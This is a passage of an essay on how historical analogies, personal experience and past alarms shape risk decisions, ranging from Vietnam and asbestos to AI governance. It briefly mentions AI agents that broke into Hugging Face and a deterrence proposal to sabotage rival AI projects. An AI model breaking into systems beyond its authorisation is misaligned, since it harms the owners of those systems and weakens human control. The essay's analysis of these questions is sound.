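Officials deciding what to do in Vietnam used the Korean War for all six jobs. In 1950 North Korea invaded the South, and the United States intervened and saved it. Officials who compared Vietnam to Korea saw a communist state attacking its southern neighbour, while others saw a civil war. They could therefore believe that intervention was just and would probably work. They also remembered that Chinese armies entered the Korean War when American forces approached China's border, which gave them a reason to escalate in small steps. *China and the Escalation of the Vietnam War* (Lin, 2004) likewise finds that the possibility of direct Chinese intervention shaped the strategy of gradual escalation.

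Munich mostly affected how officials saw the stakes in Vietnam. If Vietnam was another Czechoslovakia, abandoning it would bring a larger war later. But officials could learn little from Munich about how to fight the war or whether the United States could win it.

The main comparison on the other side was with Dien Bien Phu, the fortified French base whose fall to Vietnamese communist forces in 1954 ended France's war in Indochina. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that the Americans could be defeated too. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, replied in a memo to Johnson that the cases were different because France had been a colonial power trying to hold on to its rule, and the French public had turned against the war. Those differences were real, but Ball was worried about fighting guerrillas in the jungle among a population that wouldn't cooperate, and on that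 point the cases were much closer than Bundy's comparison suggested.

Bundy did not apply the same scrutiny to Korea. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the major communist powers directed the Korean War, while the Vietnam War had local roots, and that options that seemed to work in Korea failed in Vietnam. If so, American officials made the mayor's mistake by relying on obvious similarities (a communist North, an anti-communist South and an American ally in Asia) that had not decided the earlier war.

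The case for fighting in Korea had itself drawn partly on Munich. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) quotes Harry Truman telling Congress in July 1950 that the lesson of the 1930s was to meet aggression firmly. Fifteen years later, Korea had become an analogy for Vietnam. Korea and Munich were therefore not independent evidence for intervening there, though they may have felt like it.

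### Whether analogies guide decisions or only sell them

On a more cynical view, leaders choose a policy and then look for history to support it. E-International Relations describes political actors invoking historical lessons to sell policies they favour for other reasons. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, argues that analogies have increasingly served to justify ideological commitments since the "War on Terror" began in 2001. He also gives an older example from 1956, when the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wanted American support for military action against Egypt, which had seized the Suez Canal. Eden wrote to President Eisenhower comparing the seizure to Hitler's early moves in the 1930s.

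Khong argues that analogies can teach us about decisions as well as speeches, because they explain in some detail what the Johnson administration chose to do in Vietnam. A wish to contain communism could have led to heavier bombing, a bigger invasion or the gradual escalation that Johnson approved. The memory of Chinese intervention in Korea helps explain why he chose gradual escalation. If officials had needed an analogy only to sell the war, Munich would have been enough, but it gives no reason to escalate slowly.

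Officials also used these comparisons in private, with no public to persuade. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials also try to persuade each other, as Eden did in his letter. But Mumford's own account of the days after the attacks of September 11, 2001 supports Khong. At a meeting the next day, President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War. He thought Vietnam was the better analogy. Bush wanted to prepare Americans for a long war, but he was also deciding what kind of war to fight. Brookings (2016) similarly describes policymakers using history both to understand unfamiliar problems and to promote their policies, often without noticing that they are using it.

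If leaders used analogies only to sell policies, we would expect analogies to be unusually persuasive. Blair and colleagues tested this in three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2030, and about the president's response. Some also read that the president had justified the response with a historical analogy, which in the Taiwan scenario was Munich. When the president used an analogy, the share of participants who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. Analogies raised participants' opinion of the president's qualities, such as competence and knowledge of history, by about twice as much.

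Analogies were more persuasive than an appeal to the president's gut feeling, but no more persuasive than an appeal to expert advice. So their persuasiveness doesn't explain why leaders use them so often when citing experts would work as well. Blair and colleagues suggest that analogies may be especially useful to leaders in making up their own minds, as Khong argued, or that leaders may overestimate how persuasive analogies are.

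In one experiment, the president cited the Bosnian War to justify protecting a persecuted minority in Myanmar. The analogy was about as persuasive when participants read that America had acted too late in Bosnia, a past failure, as when they read that it had saved lives there, a past success. Analogies to Vietnam and to the Philippine–American War had no clear effect when the president used them to explain a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites. They were arguments against trying to change Iran's regime, and gave no direct support to the strike he had chosen. People who cite past disasters to argue for a particular AI policy may face the same problem, because a disaster may show that doing nothing is unwise without showing that their policy is the right response.

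### How much a reminder of the past changes people's minds

In the Taiwan experiment, the president stated the comparison and drew the conclusion himself. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether a comparison could influence people when nobody had made it for them. He first asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

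He then gave 42 political science students an imaginary international crisis and asked what the United States should do. Only small details differed between versions. In one, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in boxcars. In another, it took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after Johnson's secretary of state, and refugees fled in small boats. These details had no bearing on the right policy, but students who read the ones from the Second World War recommended a more forceful response than those who read the ones from Vietnam. Ghilani and colleagues point out that the cues had this effect even though the students didn't consciously see the crisis as more like one war than the other.

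This experiment had only 42 students spread over several versions, and small experiments tend to overstate the effects they detect. Ghilani and colleagues ran larger experiments about real events. In March 2015, 132 mostly Belgian psychology students read a short text about the origins of the Second World War. Half read that the harsh treatment of Germany in the 1919 Treaty of Versailles had helped to cause the war, and half read that the appeasement of Germany at Munich had. In what they believed was a separate study, they then read an invented news article about negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, which described the American position as either uncompromising or conciliatory. Finally, they estimated how likely Iran was to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, build weapons or give up its programme.

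If the students carried the lesson over, those who had read about Versailles should have worried more about an uncompromising America, and those who had read about Munich should have worried more about a conciliatory one. They did not do so reliably, and neither did the 392 British adults in a 2016 repeat of the study. But in both studies, people who knew less about current affairs leaned in the expected direction.

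The other two studies used different historical events. In one, 361 people read either that American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of September 2001 or that they had prevented something worse. Those who read that the strikes had backfired were more pessimistic about Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State, but no more likely to expect a terrorist attack in Italy. In the other, 397 people read that an independence referendum had been either a major or a minor cause of the war in Kosovo. The two groups' predictions about Catalonia did not differ.

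Pooling all four studies, Ghilani and colleagues estimated that a discouraging lesson made predictions gloomier by an average of 0.08 standard deviations (d = −0.08), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the British study, where answers had a standard deviation of about 39 points on a scale from −100 to 100, a shift of that size would be about 3 points. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had read the discouraging lesson would be the gloomier of the two about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

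For people one standard deviation below average in knowledge of current affairs, the effect was d = −0.24, or about 9 points on the same scale. That estimate is firmer, but its range of plausible values just included zero when the researchers allowed for real differences between the four studies.

These results count against the idea that a speaker can swing educated people's expectations just by mentioning Munich. A shift of 3 points would change someone's decision only if they were already close to their threshold for acting. The results are much weaker evidence about analogies that people choose for themselves. Participants read one short text that somebody else had chosen, and nobody asked them to connect it with the news. An official who has believed in the lesson of Munich for thirty years, and whose colleagues all believe in it too, is in a very different position. Knowledge does not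 seem to protect officials either, since Johnson's advisers were well informed and used analogies constantly. Ghilani and colleagues wondered whether people with very little or a great deal of knowledge might lean on analogies more than those in between, but they found no sign of this.

### Four precedents for governing AI

In the AI debate, people propose whole systems of regulation based on an analogy. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines four technologies whose governance influential people had already suggested copying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites. Others wanted the openness of the early internet, or a pause like the one biologists observed on some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s.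 The fourth technology was encryption software, whose export the US government tried to restrict until the late 1990s.

He doesn't say which of the four AI resembles most. He asks what would have to be true of AI for each precedent to be useful:

| Precedent | What AI would have to be like | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Very dangerous, expensive to develop, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track | Set up an international agency to control the risks and share the benefits |
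| The internet | Little threat to life or national security | Fund early research and leave most rules to private standards bodies |
| Genetic engineering | Dangerous but cheap to develop | Help researchers agree on limits through trusted scientific bodies |
| Encryption | Dangerous but cheap to develop, and easy to copy | Avoid aggressive controls, which hurt American firms and did not stop determined users |

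Anyone who says that AI is like nuclear technology has therefore already taken a view on how dangerous AI is, how much it costs to build and whether anyone can track it. Those questions are in dispute, and the analogy can't settle them. Different parts of the same AI system may also fit different rows. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle count, as they count nuclear material. The finished model is a set of files, and anyone who obtains them can copy them as easily as encryption software.

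The answers also depend on what one counts as part of the past case. Vermeer classifies genetic engineering as having no dual use, meaning no military use alongside the peaceful one, because he deliberately leaves out biological weapons. If he had included them, genetic engineering would have looked more like nuclear technology and might have seemed a better precedent for strict international control.

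### Nuclear weapons as a source of ideas

Researchers who worry about catastrophe use the nuclear precedent more than the other three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works apply the analogy to four problems: the early governance of a new technology, rivalry between states, international agreements, and safety rules within a country.

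Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can point to many differences. AI has thousands of purposes rather than one, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Software is harder to detect than uranium, and AI changes faster than international agencies do. There has also been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger.

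Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the critics misunderstand what the analogy is for. Few of the 43 works propose copying a nuclear institution unchanged. Some borrow concepts, such as "mutual assured destruction", the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed. One proposal adapts this into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Other works study nuclear history for mistakes to avoid. Still others cite the radical plans of the 1940s, when statesmen seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear activity under international control, to argue that equally ambitious plans for AI deserve a hearing.

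This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but some similarity is still necessary. For example, Hatz draws a warning from the literature that AI proposals shouldn't lock in one country's lead, because the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control that it saw as a way to preserve American dominance. The warning is useful only if China today would object for the same reason. Uranium and software can be very different, as long as the cause of the failure still applies. Using history as a source of ideas requires less similarity, since an idea can be good wherever it came from.

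We also can't learn from the 43 works how often the comparison misleads people. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so her sample consists largely of people who found the comparison worth pursuing. Even they draw different lessons from the same years. On secrecy, one found that early efforts to keep nuclear research quiet had limited or ambiguous success. Another concluded that secrets would leak so quickly that AI developers shouldn't put off safety work until the last moment. A third warned that secrecy damages the trust countries need in order to cooperate.

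### Electricity, the internet and technology that acts

The best-known alternative to the nuclear analogy comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It places AI in a reference class with electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology can still transform the world, as both of those did, but people stay in control of it and its effects arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

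Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is how long earlier technologies took to spread. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from swapping steam engines for electric motors until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course. Researchers may improve AI models quickly, but companies still have to turn them into useful products, and then workers and organisations have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, which is a long time in AI but short compared with the decades electricity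 took to raise productivity.

Policy depends heavily on which class AI is placed in. If AI is a normal technology, a sudden catastrophe is unlikely (low p in the action-threshold formula) and strict controls would sacrifice a great deal (high C). Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose drastic measures aimed at superintelligence. They favour safety rules for each industry, research to reduce uncertainty, and making society more resilient.

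They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that might outgrow us. Like the Persuasion essay, they deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They note that people have always used tools to increase their power, and they expect people working with AI to remain a match for AI working alone in most areas that matter.

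The obvious reply is that AI, unlike the other technologies in the class, can act by itself and help design its successor. People had to work out how to rearrange factories around the electric motor, whereas AI agents can do some of that work themselves. If past technologies spread slowly because people needed time to work out how to use them, AI could spread faster than electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate much of this. They note that AI developers already rely heavily on AI, and they expect its role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement suddenly accelerates. They also think that much of the delay comes from outside the technology. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to test them on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. New medicines need trials, and much of what an organisation knows is not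 written down where an AI system could read it. Faster research would not remove these obstacles. They also believe that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its use in society, not from its development.

The claim about risks is the hardest to support with the history of electricity. Electricity's benefits came late because thousands of firms had to reorganise first, but a dangerous AI system could do harm before firms reorganise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not yet been put to ordinary use. One incident doesn't refute the essay, and its defenders can reasonably call the break-in an industrial accident, but it does show that slow adoption doesn't ensure safety. A person could expect AI to raise productivity as slowly as electricity did and still fear losing control of it next year.

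People who put AI outside the class of normal technologies have no base rate to work from, because AI is so far the only technology that acts on its own and builds its successors. General-purpose technologies are few, but their histories are long and well documented, so one can at least estimate how fast they spread.

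## How lived experience changes readiness to act

People tend to give more weight to events they experienced closely, whereas a base rate weights every case in a reference class equally. In 1965, Dean Rusk and George Ball could read the same histories, but each relied on the war he had watched closely when he thought about Vietnam. Rusk, then secretary of state, saw another Korea. He had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia when the Korean War broke out. Ball feared another Dien Bien Phu, having worked closely with the French as a lawyer while they were losing in Indochina.

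Experience can make people readier to act by raising their estimate of p, the probability of harm, or by making the loss feel bigger, which lowers their action threshold. Suppose the mayor of the river town lost her own house in the flood twelve years ago. She may now evacuate because she thinks a flood is likelier than the forecasters do. Or she may accept their 8 per cent forecast and evacuate anyway, because she now puts the harm at $15 million instead of $10 million, which lowers her threshold from 10 per cent to just under 7. The decision looks the same either way, and most studies can't be used to determine which change caused it.

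### Firsthand, early and shared

The political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) which events most shape how leaders see later ones. An event has more influence if the leader experienced it firsthand, if it came early in his adult life or career, and if it had serious consequences for him or his country. It has less influence if he knows of enough other events to see alternatives. Young people know of few other events, so the first big one can shape the beliefs they use to interpret the rest. A major war meets Jervis's conditions for millions of young people at once and may leave a generation with the same fears.

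Jervis thought his own career fitted the pattern. He was born in 1940, and in *How I Got Here* he recalls that his first memories were of the Second World War and then the Cold War. The early Cold War led him to the question he later studied, whether threats deter or provoke an enemy.

His evidence came mostly from case histories, and a biographer who knows what a leader did can nearly always find something in the leader's youth to explain it. Anthony Eden had resigned as foreign secretary in 1938 in a quarrel over appeasing Mussolini, which seems to explain why he compared the Suez crisis to the 1930s. But he made that comparison in a letter to Eisenhower, who had commanded the armies that beat Hitler in western Europe and still opposed the attack on Egypt. A better test would study many people and measure their experience independently of what they did next.

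### Investors who lived through a crash

Economists can measure a person's experience of the stock market because they know what it returned in every year of that person's life. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used surveys of American households' finances from 1960 to 2007 to test the old belief that people who lived through the Great Depression shied away from stocks. For each household, they averaged the market's yearly returns since the birth of its head, and estimated from the data how much weight to give recent years. People who had lived through poor market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own stocks, and those who did own stocks put less of their money into them.

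Old and young people differ in many ways besides the crashes they remember, so the study looked at how the gap in stock ownership between them changed over time. In the 1960s, older Americans remembered the Depression, while the young had known mostly good years. By the early 1980s, young people had lived through mostly bad years, and their rate of stock ownership had fallen relative to that of older people.

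The crash of 2008 shows how big the estimated effect is. Stocks lost about 36 per cent after inflation, compared with a gain of 8.2 per cent in an average year, a difference of 44 points. That year made up 6.7 per cent of a 30-year-old's weighted experience, so it lowered the average return they had experienced by about 3 points. Malmendier and Nagel calculate that this would cut stock ownership among 30-year-olds by about 6 percentage points, from about 20 per cent. The drop for 60-year-olds would be half as large. Both figures are projections from data collected before the crash.

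The data support Jervis only in part. Firsthand experience matters, and a crash affects the young more at the time, but the effect fades. When the 30-year-old reaches 40, the crash makes up 3.8 per cent of his experience, and at 60 only 1.7 per cent. Recent years always count for more than early ones in these data, so later events can outweigh what people lived through when young.

The effect is also narrow. Bad years for stocks or bonds put people off that investment but not the other. If hard times made people timid in general, they should have invested less in both. The effect isn't universal, either. *About depression babies and red diaper babies* (Cordes and Dierkes, 2017) found that the economic growth people had lived through predicted stock ownership among those raised in West Germany, but not among those raised in the communist East.

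### Central bankers and inflation

Ordinary investors may not know much financial history, but members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, do. They also all get the same forecast from their staff. If experience only substituted for knowledge, it should hardly affect them.

*The Making of Hawks and Doves* (Malmendier, Nagel and Yan, 2020) estimates the inflation rate each member of the Federal Open Market Committee would have expected if they had learned only from their own lifetime. In the model, members revise their beliefs each quarter by a fraction of that quarter's surprise, equal to about 3 divided by their age in quarters. The fraction is 1.9 per cent for a 40-year-old and 1.1 per cent for a 70-year-old, so younger members change their minds faster, whether inflation rises or falls. In the late 1970s, the model gives the youngest members the highest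 forecasts. After inflation fell in the 1980s, it shows them adjusting to lower inflation sooner than older members.

The researchers compared these forecasts with 7,350 votes at 659 meetings between 1951 and 2014. Members nearly always vote for the chair's proposal, but they dissented 265 times as "hawks", who wanted tighter policy to hold inflation down, and 160 times as "doves", who wanted looser policy. The experience-based forecasts of members at the same meeting typically differed by about 0.1 percentage points. A forecast 0.1 points higher raised the chance of a hawkish dissent by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 4.0 per cent, and cut the chance of a dovish one by about 0.8 points, from 2.4 per cent. Each change is roughly a third of the usual rate, though even members who had lived through unusually high inflation voted with the chair most of the time.

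The members' published forecasts suggest that experience changed what they believed, not only how much they disliked inflation. Between 1992 and 2004 they gave about 37 per cent of the weight to their experience and 63 per cent to the staff forecast. Having a doctorate in economics made little difference to the size of the effect of experience. Christina and David Romer had earlier found that members became less accurate when they departed from the staff forecast.

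Malmendier and colleagues estimate that interest rates in the 2000s would have been half to one percentage point lower if the committee had relied only on the staff forecast. Committee members' memories apparently made them more cautious about inflation than the staff's evidence justified. It is less clear whether this caution hurt the country, since some economists blame the low interest rates of those years for the housing bubble.

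Henry Wallich had a far more extreme past than the other members, having lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child. He served as a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986 and dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the bank's history. The study counts 26 of these dissents, 24 of them hawkish. One case can't establish a rule, but Wallich fits Jervis's account of lasting early impressions better than the investors do. He was warning of a real danger for part of his term, since American inflation passed 14 per cent in 1980. His childhood may have helped him see it, but it would probably have inclined him to expect inflation in a calm decade too.

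Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reports that Malmendier and Nagel, both born in Germany, had noticed that older relatives who remembered the hyperinflation had different attitudes to investing.

### Thirty quiet years

Most people who face a rare danger have never lived through it. In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who read about a risk with people who learned about it from experience. They gave 100 Israeli students a series of choices between two gambles. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

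One choice resembled a decision about whether to take a precaution. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better, since the gamble lost 3.2 points on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who pressed the buttons. Across the experiment's six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction that suggested the button-pressers gave rare outcomes too little weight.

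The main reason is that the students had seen too few rare outcomes. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times before making each choice, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Small samples tend to under-represent rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the expected average is two disasters each, but about 392 people will see one or none, 285 will see exactly two, and 323 will see more.

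Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that this accounts for almost all of the result. They repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what each student had seen, with a typical correlation of 0.97. On this view, people learn well enough from experience, but their experience is often unrepresentative. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They agreed that small samples were the largest cause, but found that a gap remained even when the samples were almost perfectly representative. So giving people better statistics should help, but they may still choose differently than they would have from the statistics alone.

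If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance of going 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. About three in four 30-year careers would therefore pass without the disaster, and an official retiring from one of them might sincerely say that she had never known it to happen.

Her quiet career is weak evidence of safety. Suppose she initially thought the yearly risk was equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Thirty quiet years have a 74 per cent chance under the first figure and a 97 per cent chance under the second, so her confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50 to 43 per cent. The same record would be strong evidence against a yearly risk as large as 10 per cent, which would leave only a 4 per cent chance of 30 quiet years.

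The unlucky quarter, who do live through the disaster, may make the opposite mistake. In the button experiment, students who had seen a rare bad outcome less often than its odds implied later chose the gamble containing it 92 per cent of the time, compared with only half the time for those who had seen it at least that often. A rare danger therefore seems likely to leave most people too relaxed and a few too frightened, even though all of them are generalising honestly from their own lives.

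Reading about a risk can also lead people to overestimate it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who look up a childhood vaccine and read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The parents may then give the risk more weight than it deserves. Their doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen a case, and so may give the risk too little weight.

### Near misses

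Some years pass without disaster only because of luck. Insulating foam had broken off during several launches of the space shuttle. The crews returned safely each time, and NASA's managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people judge near-misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of whom worked for NASA, read about a project manager who cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, a design flaw caused trouble, but the sun happened to be in the right position to save the mission. In a third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions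 in all three, but participants judged the manager who got lucky much more like the one who succeeded than the one who failed.

In another experiment, participants decided whether an imaginary Mars rover should drive on through a storm. All were told the same odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had already come through storms undamaged were more willing to risk it. Surviving a storm can be evidence of safety when nobody knows the odds, but these participants did know them, and Dillon and Tinsley concluded that past luck had made the same odds feel less dangerous.

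A near miss can also alarm people. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin varied how they described earlier escapes from hazards such as hurricanes and oil-drilling accidents. People took fewer precautions when the description suggested a disaster that did not happen, and more when it included signs of how close the harm had come. The break-in at Hugging Face could be described either way. Most of these experiments used imaginary situations, so they are better evidence that the description matters than of how much it matters to an official with a real budget.

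### Repeated false alarms

People learn something different from a false alarm, because those who acted on it went to the trouble of taking a precaution they didn't need. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested the effect in experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then issued it again. Signs of fear, such as heart rate, were weaker after the second warning. However, the volunteers had no way to protect themselves, so the experiments didn't show whether a false alarm also makes people less likely to take precautions.

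About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used that variation to study tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, after allowing for other differences such as the tornado's strength.

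Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings. Forecasters therefore couldn't expect to save lives just by issuing more or fewer warnings and, like the radar operator, needed better information.

The study counted casualties but did not observe what people did when the sirens sounded. Surveys that ask about behaviour have less consistent results. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took protective action. People didn't know the ratio and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents of the Carolinas after two hurricanes in the summer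 of 1996. Few said that a needless evacuation order for the first hurricane had influenced their decision about the second.

These findings can be reconciled if people tolerate false alarms they understand. When a hurricane turns away at the last moment, people can see that it was a danger, and the forecasters don't look foolish. But the surveys rely on people's own accounts, which may make their behavior sound more sensible than it was. Casualty figures are less open to this bias. Taken together, the evidence suggests that false alarms sometimes weaken responses outside the laboratory, but that a few of them do not reliably make people stop listening.

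How a warning is worded may matter as much as how often it is wrong. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015) reports an experiment in which participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes raised false alarms. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, and lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. Participants made better decisions, and followed the advice more often, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

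Officials can allow for this effect when they set a threshold. In the earlier example, the threshold was 5 per cent and the precaution removed 40 per cent of the loss. If alarm fatigue reduced that 40 per cent to 30, the threshold would rise to 6.7 per cent. Some fatigue therefore justifies warning slightly less often, but not ignoring a danger well above the threshold.

### What people say changed their minds about AI

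None of these experiments involved AI, so applying them to it is an inference. What people in the debate have said about themselves is more direct evidence.

Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He attributed the change largely to what new language models could do, and often mentioned a Google system that could explain why a joke was funny. He had spent his career building such systems and was surprised by their progress, but no disaster had frightened him.

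Joe Biden's concern also seems to have come partly from seeing the technology at work. When he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had heard cloned voices. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain and found more to worry about in it. Only the fake images and cloned voices were evidence of AI's risks, specifically deception and fraud, though the film may have been more vivid than any briefing.

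Experience may have pushed Oren Cass the other way. He worried that years of arguing about climate change had made him too quick to dismiss warnings about AI. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, but Cass had disputed the earlier alarms himself, so he may also have been defending a position.

Such accounts are weak evidence of what changed people's minds, because people often don't know and prefer explanations that make them look reasonable. They also describe fairly small experiences. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and the public has used powerful chatbots only since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the risk of catastrophe had been a steady 10 per cent a year, the chance of four years without one would still have been 66 per cent. The risk is unlikely to have been steady, since the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, so the early years without a catastrophe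 are poor evidence about the newer models.

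## How often past alarms were justified

Powerful AI is too new to have much of a safety record, so people look to earlier alarms about other dangers. Some conclude that alarms are usually wrong, and others that people usually ignore warnings until it is too late. Both could be true, because most alarms might be false even if people miss most real dangers.

### The latest in a series of panics

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, a technology specialist at the Washington research organisation CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, but obesity spread instead. In the early 1970s writers thought the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, but it now has 8 billion. In 2019 a pundit warned that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, but Lewis puts the toll of Covid-19 at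 7 million over three years. People have feared since the Luddites of the early nineteenth century that machines would abolish work, but in Lewis's account automation has always created more jobs than it destroyed. Other writers add that successive generations of adults expected novels, comic books and video games to ruin the young.

The argument is strongest when it explains why such alarms keep failing. Lewis points out that frightening stories attract bigger audiences than cheerful ones, and that companies and commentators profit from the attention. The famine and overpopulation forecasters also mistakenly extended a trend and assumed that nobody would respond to it. But farmers adopted higher-yielding wheat and rice, and families had fewer children. If fears about AI come from the same taste for frightening stories and the same neglect of adaptation, the earlier failures are evidence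 against them. False alarms can also do great harm. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, a government worried about population growth sterilised millions of people, many under coercion.

Some of Lewis's examples are weaker than they look. His figure for Covid-19 counts only confirmed deaths, whereas the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overstated the number, but a pandemic did arrive within about a year, so it is odd to call the warning a panic. Lewis himself wrote in *Waiting for Skynet* that movable type led to "centuries of turmoil", so anyone who worried about the printing press in 1500 had a point. He also considers nuclear weapons the only technology ever to threaten human existence, but counting failed alarms would not have helped anyone in 1945 to recognise that exception.

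### A century of warnings about asbestos

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). The agency asked specialists to find the earliest warnings about 14 hazards, trace how people responded to those warnings, and describe the costs. It published a second volume in 2013. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes one of the longest delays in the first volume.

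Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old patient who said that ten people had worked in his room at an asbestos factory and that the other nine were dead. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

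The British government eventually ordered a proper study, which appeared in 1930. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of workers who had spent 20 years or more in the industry and in none of those with less than four years. New regulations in 1931 required dust control in parts of the manufacturing process, but the authorities brought only two prosecutions between then and 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving asbestos workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer that can result from only a few months of exposure. Britain's complete ban took effect in 1999, a century after Deane's report.

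One reason for the delay was that the diseases took between 10 and 40 years to appear. By the time workers fell ill, their factory was usually cleaner than when they had started, so managers could say the danger was in the past, and nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years. Healthy survivors also made the work look safer than it was, because those who had died of asbestos disease were no longer there to be counted. Gee, who visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, remembers workers pointing to the pensioners who came to the annual party.

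Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban on asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have avoided 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders. The estimate comes from a study for Greenpeace, which is not neutral, but even a third of that harm would be a terrible consequence of delay.

How badly people underreacted depends on what they could have known and done at the time. The case for banning asbestos was weak in 1898, since it protected people from fire and had few substitutes. But Deane's evidence justified better ventilation and a count of deaths among asbestos workers, both of which were possible and fairly cheap. By 1965 the evidence on cancer was strong and industry already had substitutes for some uses, so a ban was much easier to defend.

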